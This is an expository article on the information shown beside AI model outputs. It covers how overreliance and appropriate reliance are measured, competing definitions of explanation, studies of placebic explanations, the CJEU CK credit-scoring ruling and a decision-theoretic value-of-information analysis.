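# Information Shown Beside a Model's Output: When It Counts as Explanation and How It Affects User Judgement

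## Model outputs, what is shown beside them, and how user judgement is measured

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems leave the final decision to a person. The system produces a *model output*, which is a prediction, recommendation or answer for one case, and a doctor, loan officer, judge or chatbot user decides what to do with it. Designers usually show something beside the output, such as a percentage, a highlighted picture, a source link or a paragraph of reasons. *Accompanying information* is the general term for anything that appears with a model output to help the user judge or use it.

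Showing information beside a model's output might help people catch more of the model's mistakes, but only experiments can show whether it does. Psychologists studied how people take advice from other people long before anyone studied advice from AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of studies with AI advisers to around 2020, and *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers. Those papers differ in the task, the information shown and the measure of success, so their results are hard to compare without some fixed terms.

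### The forms on one screen

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole with a tool for examining skin lesions, and the screen displays one word, "melanoma". From that word alone, the dermatologist can't tell whether this is an easy case for the tool or one of its mistakes. The designers could add a score such as 87%, a what-if statement, a note on the images used to train the model, photographs of similar lesions with their biopsy results, a heat map highlighting the parts of the photograph that most influenced the output, or a paragraph of reasons.

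| Form | On the melanoma screen | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence cue | "87%", or a shortlist of three diagnoses | How likely is the output to be right? |
| Counterfactual prediction | "With an even border, the output would be 'benign'" | What would the output be if the input were different? |
| Contextual note | "Few training images showed dark skin" | What facts about the case, the evidence or the system bear on the output? |
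| Similar cases | Three earlier lesions with biopsy results | What did lesions that look like this one turn out to be? |
| Heat map | Colour over the lower left edge of the mole | Which parts of the image influenced the output most? |
| Written reasons | A paragraph about colour and border | What considerations support the output? |

Most of these exist in real dermatology tools or prototypes. In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues presented the results of a single neural network as a probability for each possible disease, as one probability that the lesion was malignant, or as a set of similar images. The disease-by-disease probabilities helped people more than the similar images did. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, also lists a tool that displays its top three diagnoses. *Human-centered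 AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counted 26 papers on explainable skin-cancer tools, of which 17 used image-based explanations and eight used text. The most common image technique was Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map and appeared in seven papers.

Researchers often call almost everything in the table an "explanation", including items that give no reason for the model's output. Lai and colleagues make a different distinction, between information about one output and information about the model as a whole. The 87% changes from patient to patient, while the note about dark skin is the same for everyone and helps with a particular mole only when the dermatologist connects it with the patient being examined.

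### Three experimental groups

An experiment on accompanying information can have up to three groups. One group does the task without the model output. Another, the *output-only condition*, sees only the model output. The third sees the output and the added information being studied, such as the heat map.

Suppose that dermatologists diagnose 70% of lesions correctly on their own, 80% with the model's output alone, and 79% with the output and a heat map. (The figures are invented.) To measure the effect of the heat map, a researcher should compare the second and third groups, because both see the output and only the third sees the heat map. Here the heat map lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A researcher who instead compared the third group with the first would find a gain of nine points and might credit the heat map, although the gain came from the output.

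Two studies made the proper comparison, between a model's output with an explanation and the output alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explaining system than with a standard one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested 274 people. One group saw only the model's advice, and the others also saw which features had mattered, similar examples, or both. None of these additions improved reliance on any measure, and the groups shown examples accepted wrong advice more often.

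The group that works without the model is still useful, because without it nobody can tell whether the tool is worth having, or whether a person and the model together do better than either does alone.

### Reliance, trust and the user's own confidence

*Overreliance* is following a model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe what a person does in a single case, so the same user can overrely in one case and underrely in another.

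*Complementary performance* means that the person and the model together do better over a whole set of cases than either does alone. If the dermatologist alone is right in 70% of cases, the model alone in 80% and the two together in 78%, the tool has helped the dermatologist a good deal, but this is not complementary performance, because copying every output would have given better results. Some authors use a less demanding standard. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) speak of complementarity whenever the final decisions are better than the model's own.

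Usage of the other terms varies too, and the differences can reverse a conclusion. Schoeffer and colleagues apply "over-reliance" to totals, so a person over-relies by following more outputs than the model gets right. In their own example, a model is right in seven cases out of ten and the user follows seven outputs, so the totals show no over-reliance or under-reliance. But those seven might include all three wrong outputs and only four of the right ones, which would leave the user correct in 40% of cases. Under the case-by-case definitions, this user overrelies three times and underrelies three times.

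Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a related contradiction in the literature. When a person with a model does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, researchers tend to infer underreliance, because copying the model more often would have helped. When they count the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong outputs, which is overreliance. Both can be true of the same data, because the inference of underreliance is about how much agreement would have been best for someone unable to tell good outputs from bad, while the error count shows where the mistakes happened.

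Reliance is behaviour, and an observer can record it. Trust is an attitude: roughly, the belief that the system will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and something is at stake. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the gap with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general and reject one particular recommendation. Time pressure can also make people follow a tool they think little of. The user's own confidence, meaning how strongly the user believes that his or her own decision is correct, is something else again. A dermatologist who feels unsure about a mole may defer to a tool without any special faith in it. (A confidence cue, by contrast, concerns the output.)

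So a questionnaire cannot replace a record of users' decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of them also asked for ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness, but the review concluded that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right outputs. If a heat map makes users trust a tool more, for example, that is desirable only if the model is accurate.

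### When more agreement means less accuracy

For a task with two possible answers, such as "melanoma" or "benign", a short formula connects reliance with the quality of decisions. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on the cases at hand. Let *a* be the share of right outputs that users agree with, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that they agree with. A user can reach the correct answer by agreeing with a right output or by rejecting a wrong one, since with two options the rejection of a wrong answer leaves the right one. The user's accuracy *A* is therefore

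A = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

Suppose a model is right with probability *p* = 0.80, and users accept right outputs with probability *a* = 0.95 and wrong ones with probability *b* = 0.60. In 1,000 cases, users accept 760 of the 800 right outputs and reject 80 of the 200 wrong ones, so 84% of their decisions are correct. The designers then add a persuasive paragraph, which raises *a* to 0.98 and *b* to 0.80. Users now accept 24 more right outputs but reject 40 fewer wrong ones, so the accuracy of their decisions falls to 82.4%. Their overall agreement with the model rises from 88% to 94.4%, and researchers who recorded only agreement could mistake this for success.

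Subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives the general condition. Writing Δa and Δb for the rises in *a* and *b*, an addition improves accuracy only if

p·Δa > (1 − p)·Δb.

At *p* = 0.80, *a* has to rise by more than a quarter of the rise in *b* for accuracy to improve. In the example *b* rose by 0.20, so *a* would have had to rise by more than 0.05, and it started at 0.95. Even perfect agreement with right outputs would only have brought accuracy back to 84%. Additions that work by persuasion often have this problem, because users already accept most of the right outputs and agreement has much more room to grow among the wrong ones.

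The effect of an addition depends on the model's accuracy as well as on users' reactions. Beside a model with *p* = 0.95, the same paragraph would raise users' accuracy from 92.25% to 94.1% if they responded exactly as before. Copying every output would have given 95%. Evidence that an addition helps beside one model is therefore weak evidence of its value beside another, unless the researchers report *a* and *b* separately.

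It also follows that the rate of agreement alone is a poor guide to quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a model that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they follow. The gap between *a* and *b* is what matters. The users who began at 84% agreed with 88% of all outputs. If they had agreed equally often with right and wrong outputs, with *a* = *b* = 0.88, they would have scored 72.8%, below the model itself. Schoeffer and colleagues prove in general that, when a model is better than chance, people who cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones can expect at best to match its accuracy, and only by following it every time.

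The formula is simplified in two ways that matter for the melanoma screen. First, it covers only two possible diagnoses. A real tool may choose among many, so a dermatologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still pick another wrong one. The second term must then be multiplied by the chance that the replacement is right, and catching errors improves accuracy less than in the two-option case. Second, accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equal mistakes. Lai and colleagues found that some researchers report false positives and false negatives separately when one is much more harmful than the other.

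### First and final answers

When a user agrees with a wrong output, *a* and *b* cannot show whether the output changed the user's mind or the user would have made the same mistake anyway.

Final answers alone don't show whether a wrong output misled users or matched a mistake they would have made anyway. For example, two groups might each see 100 wrong outputs in a two-option task and agree with 60 of them, so that *b* = 0.60 for both. Without help, the first group would have been wrong in 45 of the cases, and seeing the output changes their answer from right to wrong in 15 more. The second group would have been wrong in all 60 cases without help and never changes an answer.

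To tell them apart, researchers record a person's answer before the output appears and again afterwards. This design comes from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Schemmer and colleagues use it to define two measures, both restricted to cases where the first answer and the output differ. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched, among those where the person was wrong at first and the model right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their first answer, among those where that answer was right and the model wrong. In the imagined example, the misled group keeps 40 of its 55 correct first answers, a relative self-reliance of 73%. The other group keeps all 40 of its correct first answers and scores 100%. Cases where the person and the model agree from the start are excluded because, as *Biased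 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nothing about reliance can be inferred from them. This narrows the count of overreliance to cases where the person abandoned a correct first answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, first unaided and then with the output of a text classifier. For about half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had counted most towards the output. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without highlighting and 38.87% with it, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.87% to 69.45%. Highlighting thus seems to have led people to accept more good corrections without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad ones. Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point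 scale without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire would have given little sign that behaviour had changed.

The benefit was still small. Final accuracy was 53.94% in one group and 56.30% in the other, not a significant difference, and neither group achieved complementary performance. The accuracy figures are also a limited guide to ordinary use. The classifier was right 86% of the time on its test data, but the researchers deliberately picked reviews so that half of its outputs would be wrong. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also set *p* to 0.50, where an addition helps only if *a* rises by more than *b*. At the classifier's normal accuracy, a rise in *a* about one sixth as large as the rise in *b* would be enough.

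Other measures also use the first answer. The *switch fraction* is the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the output, whether or not the change is for the better. The *weight of advice*, used for numerical estimates, is the distance a person's estimate moves towards the model's, divided by the initial distance between the two. If someone first estimates 40, sees 60 and settles on 50, the weight of advice is one half. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has both the person's first answer and the model output. They split the shortfall into the part that comes from choosing the model too often or too seldom overall and the part that comes from choosing it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the model is may fix the first problem, while the second calls for something that helps them judge the individual case.

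Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the output has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did so. But people may stick to an answer once they have given it, and many users outside the laboratory see the output before they have formed a view, as Schoeffer and colleagues argue in defending designs that show the task and the output together. Having to think first may also change how people treat the output, so the reliance measured in these experiments may not match that of a hurried dermatologist whose screen shows "melanoma" immediately.

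The method fits chatbots even less well. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation has no single moment of advice, that a long reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and that many questions have no agreed correct answer. A user may also accept a reply's argument but reject its recommendation, and neither *a* nor *b* can represent this. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's text users keep in their own writing, whether they open the sources, and whether they eventually reach their goal.

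## What makes accompanying information an explanation

When a model outputs "melanoma", a dermatologist who asks why may want to know what led the model to that output, or what reason there is to think the mole is a melanoma. These questions can have unrelated answers. Suppose that doctors tended to lay a ruler beside moles that worried them, and that a model trained on their photographs learned to output "melanoma" whenever a ruler is in the picture. The ruler would then explain the output, but the reason to think the mole is a melanoma might be its uneven border and varied colour, even if the model used neither.

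A *model explanation* is an account of why the model produced an output, and a *justification* is an account of why the output is true or right. They are useful for different purposes. Learning that the tool relied on a ruler in the photo would put the dermatologist on guard in many other cases, though this mole may still be a melanoma. A remark about the mole's border can be checked against the patient's skin, but it gives no assurance about the tool's next output. A user who mistakes a justification for a model explanation could read a sensible paragraph about borders and colours and not realise that the tool relied on the ruler.

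### Four definitions

Researchers disagree about how much the word "explanation" covers. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 publications and found that the field lacks a shared working definition. Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. At least four definitions are in use.

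One definition comes from philosophy and psychology, where an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made this definition familiar to AI researchers. Why-questions usually imply a contrast. An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan wants to know why the bank refused it rather than approving it. The definition doesn't specify which why-question the answer must address, or whether a false answer still counts as an explanation.

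Researchers who build tools for inspecting models tend to want a stricter definition, under which an explanation must faithfully describe how the model reached its output. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition that requires an explanation of an opaque model to be both comprehensible and an accurate stand-in for that model. The paper illustrates why accuracy matters with a study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani manipulated explanations of opaque models to hide the models' unfairness, then tested whether people would believe the models were fair.

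Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" in its everyday sense, for the supporting details that a chatbot usually gives with its answer. These details serve as a justification of the answer, whether or not they reflect how the model arrived at it. The researchers acknowledge that this departs from usage in explainable AI.

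The fourth definition, from decision theory, is the most permissive. Any signal computed from the model's input and output counts as an explanation, and it is judged only by how much it could improve a decision.

### Six hard cases

Some additions to a screen count as explanations under one definition and fail under another. The table applies all four to six examples.

| Shown beside the output | Answer to a why-question | Faithful account | Supporting details | Computed signal |
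|---|---|---|---|---|
| "87%" | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
| A source link | Only through what the source contains | Only if the system drew on the source | Disputed | Yes |
| "Trained on adults only" | No | No | No | No |
| "Approved if income were higher" | Yes | Yes, but incomplete | No | Yes |
| A list of similar cases | Disputed | Only if the model compares cases | Yes | Yes |
| A fluent reason composed after the answer | Yes | Only if it happens to match the process | Yes | Yes |

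People disagree most about whether a fluent reason counts as an explanation. For someone who wants details that support the output, it is an excellent example of one, while for someone who wants a faithful account of how the system produced the output, it may be a fabrication. They can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree, because they are asking for different things.

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant, "Approved if income were higher." If the lender's model really would have approved the applicant at a higher income, the statement is true of the model and explains why the result was refusal rather than approval. It does not show that refusal was the right decision. The explanation is also incomplete, because the applicant learns that income could have changed the result but not how much it counted compared with age or address.

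Source links are hard to classify as explanations because any reason for the answer is on the linked page, not in the link itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one might treat sources as part of an explanation, but they keep the two apart to make their results easier to present. Whether a link is also faithful depends on whether the system used the page to produce its answer. It may have done so if it searched first and wrote its answer from the results, but not if it answered first and looked for support afterwards.

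A list of similar cases can be faithful too, but only for certain models. Some programs classify a mole by finding the most similar moles in a database and copying their diagnosis, so the list is the basis of the output. For most neural networks, the list is evidence that someone has gathered separately.

The note "Trained on adults only" fails all four tests. It gives no reason for the output, and it isn't computed from the case, since it is the same for every patient. A warning that appears only when the patient is a child would count as a computed signal, because it depends on the input. Yet the note may be the most useful sentence on the screen for a doctor with a ten-year-old patient, and designers who ask only whether an addition is an explanation could easily leave it out.

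### Is a confidence score an explanation?

The "87%" needs a longer discussion, because researchers treat it inconsistently. Lai and colleagues list uncertainty and explanation as separate kinds of assistance that a system can offer with a prediction. The argument for separating them runs as follows:

1. An explanation of an output gives at least one reason for it: a reason why the model produced it, or a reason why it is right.
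2. A confidence score gives only the probability that the output is right.
3. The probability that an output is right is neither a reason why it is right nor a reason why the model produced it.
4. Therefore a confidence score is not an explanation.

Premise 2 is close to a definition. For premise 3, a model could label two moles "melanoma, 87%", one because of its border and the other because of a ruler in the photo. The scores are identical even though the reasons differ, so a user can't learn the reason from the score.

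A reason to believe something is different from an account of why it is so. A thermometer reading of 39°C is an excellent reason to believe that a child has a fever, but it doesn't explain the fever. Similarly, a calibrated score of 87% is a good reason to believe an output, because 87 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. The score answers the question "why should I believe this?", so anyone who accepts every answer to every why-question as an explanation should count it as one. But if reasons for belief were enough, a regulator's approval of the tool would explain every output it gives. A badly calibrated score isn't even a good reason to believe the output.

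A more technical reply is to challenge premise 3. Many classifiers compute a score for each possible diagnosis and output the one with the highest score. For such a model, "because melanoma scored highest" is a true statement of why the model output "melanoma". But it describes only the last step, and a dermatologist will want to know why melanoma scored highest.

The score can itself be explained, but that doesn't make it an explanation. A designer could show which parts of the image raised it to 87%, or how far it would fall if the border were even. The score would then be something to explain, like the word "melanoma". If a screen displays "87%, mainly because of the uneven border", only the part about the border is an explanation.

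The argument therefore holds for both model explanations and justifications, and fails only if "explanation" includes anything that supports belief. The choice of word matters in practice because if researchers average experiments on scores with experiments on heat maps as "explanations", the result may not be accurate for either. An experiment can also mix the two on one screen, as did a study of whether software can win trust by giving reasons that contain no information.

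### Reasons with nothing in them

The idea for that study came from an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, which tested whether people respond to the content of a reason or only to its form. Experimenters sat in a library at the City University of New York and waited for someone to put papers on the copier. Just before the person paid, an experimenter asked to go first.

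The experimenter had 5 or 20 pages to copy and made one of three requests. The first gave no reason: "May I use the xerox machine?" The second added an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which only states what a copier is for. The third added a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers called the favour small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer. If people considered the content of the reason, the empty reason should have worked no better than none. If they habitually agreed to small requests that came with a reason, it should have worked as well as the real one.

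| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Both together | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, and both worked significantly better than no reason. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. The real one seemed to help, but the effect fell short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond by habit when little is at stake and consider the content of a request when granting it would inconvenience them.

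The researchers looked for the same pattern in writing by mailing a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. Doctors returned 55% of the surveys whose covering letter had what the researchers considered a familiar form, such as a signed request, and 32% of the others. The people from the telephone directory did the opposite, returning 20% of the surveys with a familiar letter and 37% of the others. The researchers later suggested that these people were used to a different kind of letter. That may be true, but because they proposed it after seeing the results, it is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

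Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found the copier experiment's data too noisy to show that people will accept any reason after "because", although later writers often cite it as proof of this. Over all the requests, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 11 points. For small favours alone, the rise was 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is stronger evidence but comes from 30 people. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours and not for large ones depends on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

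Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) reports two studies, with 42 and 96 people, that used the same set-up at copying machines and failed to reproduce the original pattern. In another of her studies, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick". Both requests contain a "because", so people were evidently listening to the reason that followed. Folkes's work is a partial replication, since she did not use exactly the original conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one that became famous. Gelman looked for other replications and found none, though he allowed that some might exist.

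Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They asked 30 people to plan a day's meals with a mock-up of a diet app. Each participant chose for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones describing how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs.

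Four people in each of the two groups with explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did. The groups with explanations also gave higher typical ratings on all but one of the trust questions in a five-point questionnaire. Participants judged the scope and content of the empty explanations about as adequate as those of the real ones.

With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues were right to describe the results without testing them for statistical significance. If the text had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to none would still occur about 9% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret because the real explanations came with the system's certainty about its recommendation. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they did so because the certainty was high, so their choice is as much evidence about the effect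 of showing certainty as about the effect of an explanation.

The "empty" explanations did have some content. One told users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The second half is vacuous, but the first half is a promise that the salad would work better. Three people who rejected the salad mentioned that promise. The four who chose it said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them.

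In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different kind of bad explanation. They studied "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the model works. Participants judged whether a song from the Eurovision Song Contest was a winner or a loser. Those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none, and people tended to go with their own intuition. Bogus explanations have content, so this is not a direct test of empty reasons, but it is evidence against the idea that anything that looks like a reason will increase agreement.

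The evidence that empty reasons increase trust is thus suggestive at best, but the possibility still matters for the design of experiments. If people who see a heat map agree with the model more often than people who see only the output, the cause could be the information in the heat map or the mere presence of something that resembles an explanation. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees an empty explanation. Comparing this group with the one that sees the real explanation would isolate the effect of the content, provided that the empty text contains no promises.

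### What users read into a true explanation

A faithful explanation can also mislead users if they think it answers a question that it doesn't. Xuan and colleagues tested how often this happens among 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms.

The participants read about models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, including glucose, insulin and body mass index. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. The others saw explanations of a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both kinds of model are simple enough to inspect directly, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was accurate and that any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

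Each person saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about something the explanation conveyed, so the correct answer was "true" or "false". The other was about something it did not convey, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct about what it conveyed | What it left open |
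|---|---|---|
| Map of the output as two measurements vary | 85% | How important those two measurements are |
| Bar chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% | Whether a measurement raises or lowers a person's risk |
| Counterfactual: the smallest change that gives a better result | 53% | How important the listed measurements are |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% | The combined effect of several measurements |

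Participants did much worse at recognizing what the explanations didn't show. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". The bar chart, for example, ranked the measurements by how much the model relied on them overall, so a long bar for BMI means that BMI matters to the model. The chart doesn't show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the prediction, but many participants thought it did.

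"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion also tended to be more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer", and the difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and for the model itself. Participants over-interpreted the map and the bar chart most, and also rated them as the easiest explanations to understand.

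Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. One statement about the bar chart was that increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. A participant who knows that excess weight is a risk factor for diabetes might answer "true" from general knowledge, without misreading the chart. Each type of explanation also had its own pair of statements, so part of the difference between types may arise because some statements were harder than others. The study measured understanding, so it can't show whether the misreadings would have led to worse decisions.

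Even so, the results show a weakness in defining explanation by faithfulness alone. All the explanations in the study were faithful, yet a large share of readers came away with beliefs that the explanations did not support. A chart of overall importance shows what the model relies on in general. If the user wants to know what drove their own result, the chart needs a note underneath saying that it doesn't show this. Xuan and colleagues likewise suggest that designers state an explanation's limits or combine explanations that cover each other's gaps.

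### The legal test in the European Union

European law determines what an explanation of some automated decisions must contain. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy. CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people in this position have a right to receive under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

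The information CK received seemed inconsistent with the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that later handled the dispute, this information showed that CK had very good credit standing. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required.

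In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let them understand which of their data the system used and how. It must be provided even if the system is complex.

The words "actually applied" make this a demand for a model explanation. If the system had worked in some other way, a lender could not meet the demand with a well-written paragraph on why lending to someone like CK would be unwise. Giving only the score would not be enough either. The CJEU added that if a company reports a result that differs from the result of the profiling it actually carried out, it must explain how it obtained the actual result.

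Yet an explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as faithful. A complex formula is the most faithful account anyone could give, but the CJEU held that neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The court based this on the purpose of the right. People subject to a decision based solely on automated processing may express their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

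A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot refuse it on that ground alone. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the CJEU also said that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A counterfactual explanation such as "Approved if income were higher" is a statement of this kind. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says only that such information could be appropriate.

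The remark does not oblige companies to provide counterfactuals or guarantee that one will be enough. CK could not learn from a single sentence about income whether the system had also used age or address, and the main test requires that people understand which of their data the system used. A safer reading is that a company would have to describe the effect of changing each important item.

It is also uncertain how well people would understand a statement about variations. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, 53% of participants correctly judged what a counterfactual conveyed, compared with 50% for the equation or tree itself, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those participants read about disease risk rather than credit, and a company could write clearer sentences than the ones they saw. But the results give little reason to assume that people who could not have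 followed the formula would understand such a statement.

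## What accompanying information can add for an ideal decision-maker

A dermatologist has a photograph of a mole, a model's output, and a heat map that software computed from the two. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to analyse whether the heat map can add anything to the photograph and output. Under their permissive definition, an explanation is worth only what it adds to a decision, and they prove that the heat map adds nothing for someone who reasons perfectly. Real users may still gain from it because they don't reason perfectly, and the theory gives a way to estimate how much they could improve.

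### The value of information

A decision task has a set of possible *actions*, such as doing a biopsy or not. The *state* is the unknown fact that determines how well an action turns out, in this case whether the patient is ill. A *utility function* scores each combination of action and state, and a *prior* gives the probability of each state before the decision-maker sees any evidence. A *signal* is anything the decision-maker sees before choosing, such as a scan, a model output or an explanation.

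In the biopsy task that Guo, Ustun and Hullman use, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount, which they set at 0.5 for their demonstration, so a biopsy is the better choice whenever the chance of illness is above 50%.

Suppose that 30 of 100 patients are ill and that a model flags 40 of the 100. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Patients | Ill | Average score with biopsy | Average score without |
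|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

A doctor who can't see the flags has to make the same choice for every patient. Biopsying everyone would score 0.30 on average and biopsying no one would score 0.50, so the best score is 0.50. A doctor who sees the flags can biopsy only the flagged patients. This scores 28 points for the ill patients in that group and 30 points for the 60 patients left alone, an average of 0.58. The difference, 0.08, is the flag's *value of information*.

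The calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates the probabilities correctly by Bayes' rule, and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the best achievable score with a signal *V* is

R(V) = Σ p(v) · maxₐ Σ p(s | v) · u(a, s),

where the outer sum runs over the possible values *v* of the signal and the inner sum over the states *s*. The value of information is R(V) minus the best score without any signal.

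Now suppose the designers add a sentence to each flag: "The model considers this scan suspicious." The sentence appears beside the same 40 patients, so the best score stays at 0.58. Suppose they instead add a note saying that 15 of the flagged scans came from a faulty scanner. Only 5 of those 15 patients are ill, compared with 23 of the other 25 flagged patients. The ideal decision-maker would now do biopsies on only those 25. The total is 23 points for the ill patients who have a biopsy plus 37.5 for the 75 patients who don't have one. The average is 0.605, which is 0.025 higher than without the note.

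The note is valuable only because it changes whether some patients have a biopsy. If doing no biopsy scored 0.3 instead of 0.5, a biopsy would be worthwhile above a 30% chance of illness. The 15 patients have a 33% chance, so they would have a biopsy with or without the note, and the note would be worth nothing.

Information can also be useful only in combination with other information. If a doctor saw no flags and knew only which 15 scans came from the faulty scanner, ill patients would be a minority both among those 15 and among the other 85, so the best policy would still be to do no biopsies, which scores 0.50. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe an extreme case in which the state depends on whether two random bits differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the state, but knowing both determines it.

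### Why a recomputed signal adds nothing

Proposition 1 of *Explanations are a Means to an End* covers a decision-maker who has the model's inputs *X* and its output *Ŷ*. If an explanation *Z* depends only on these, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The reasoning is short:

1. The inputs and the output together determine the explanation.
2. For someone who knows the inputs and the output, the explanation could not have been different, so seeing it does not change the probability of any state.
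3. With the same probabilities, the same action is best, and the expected score is the same.

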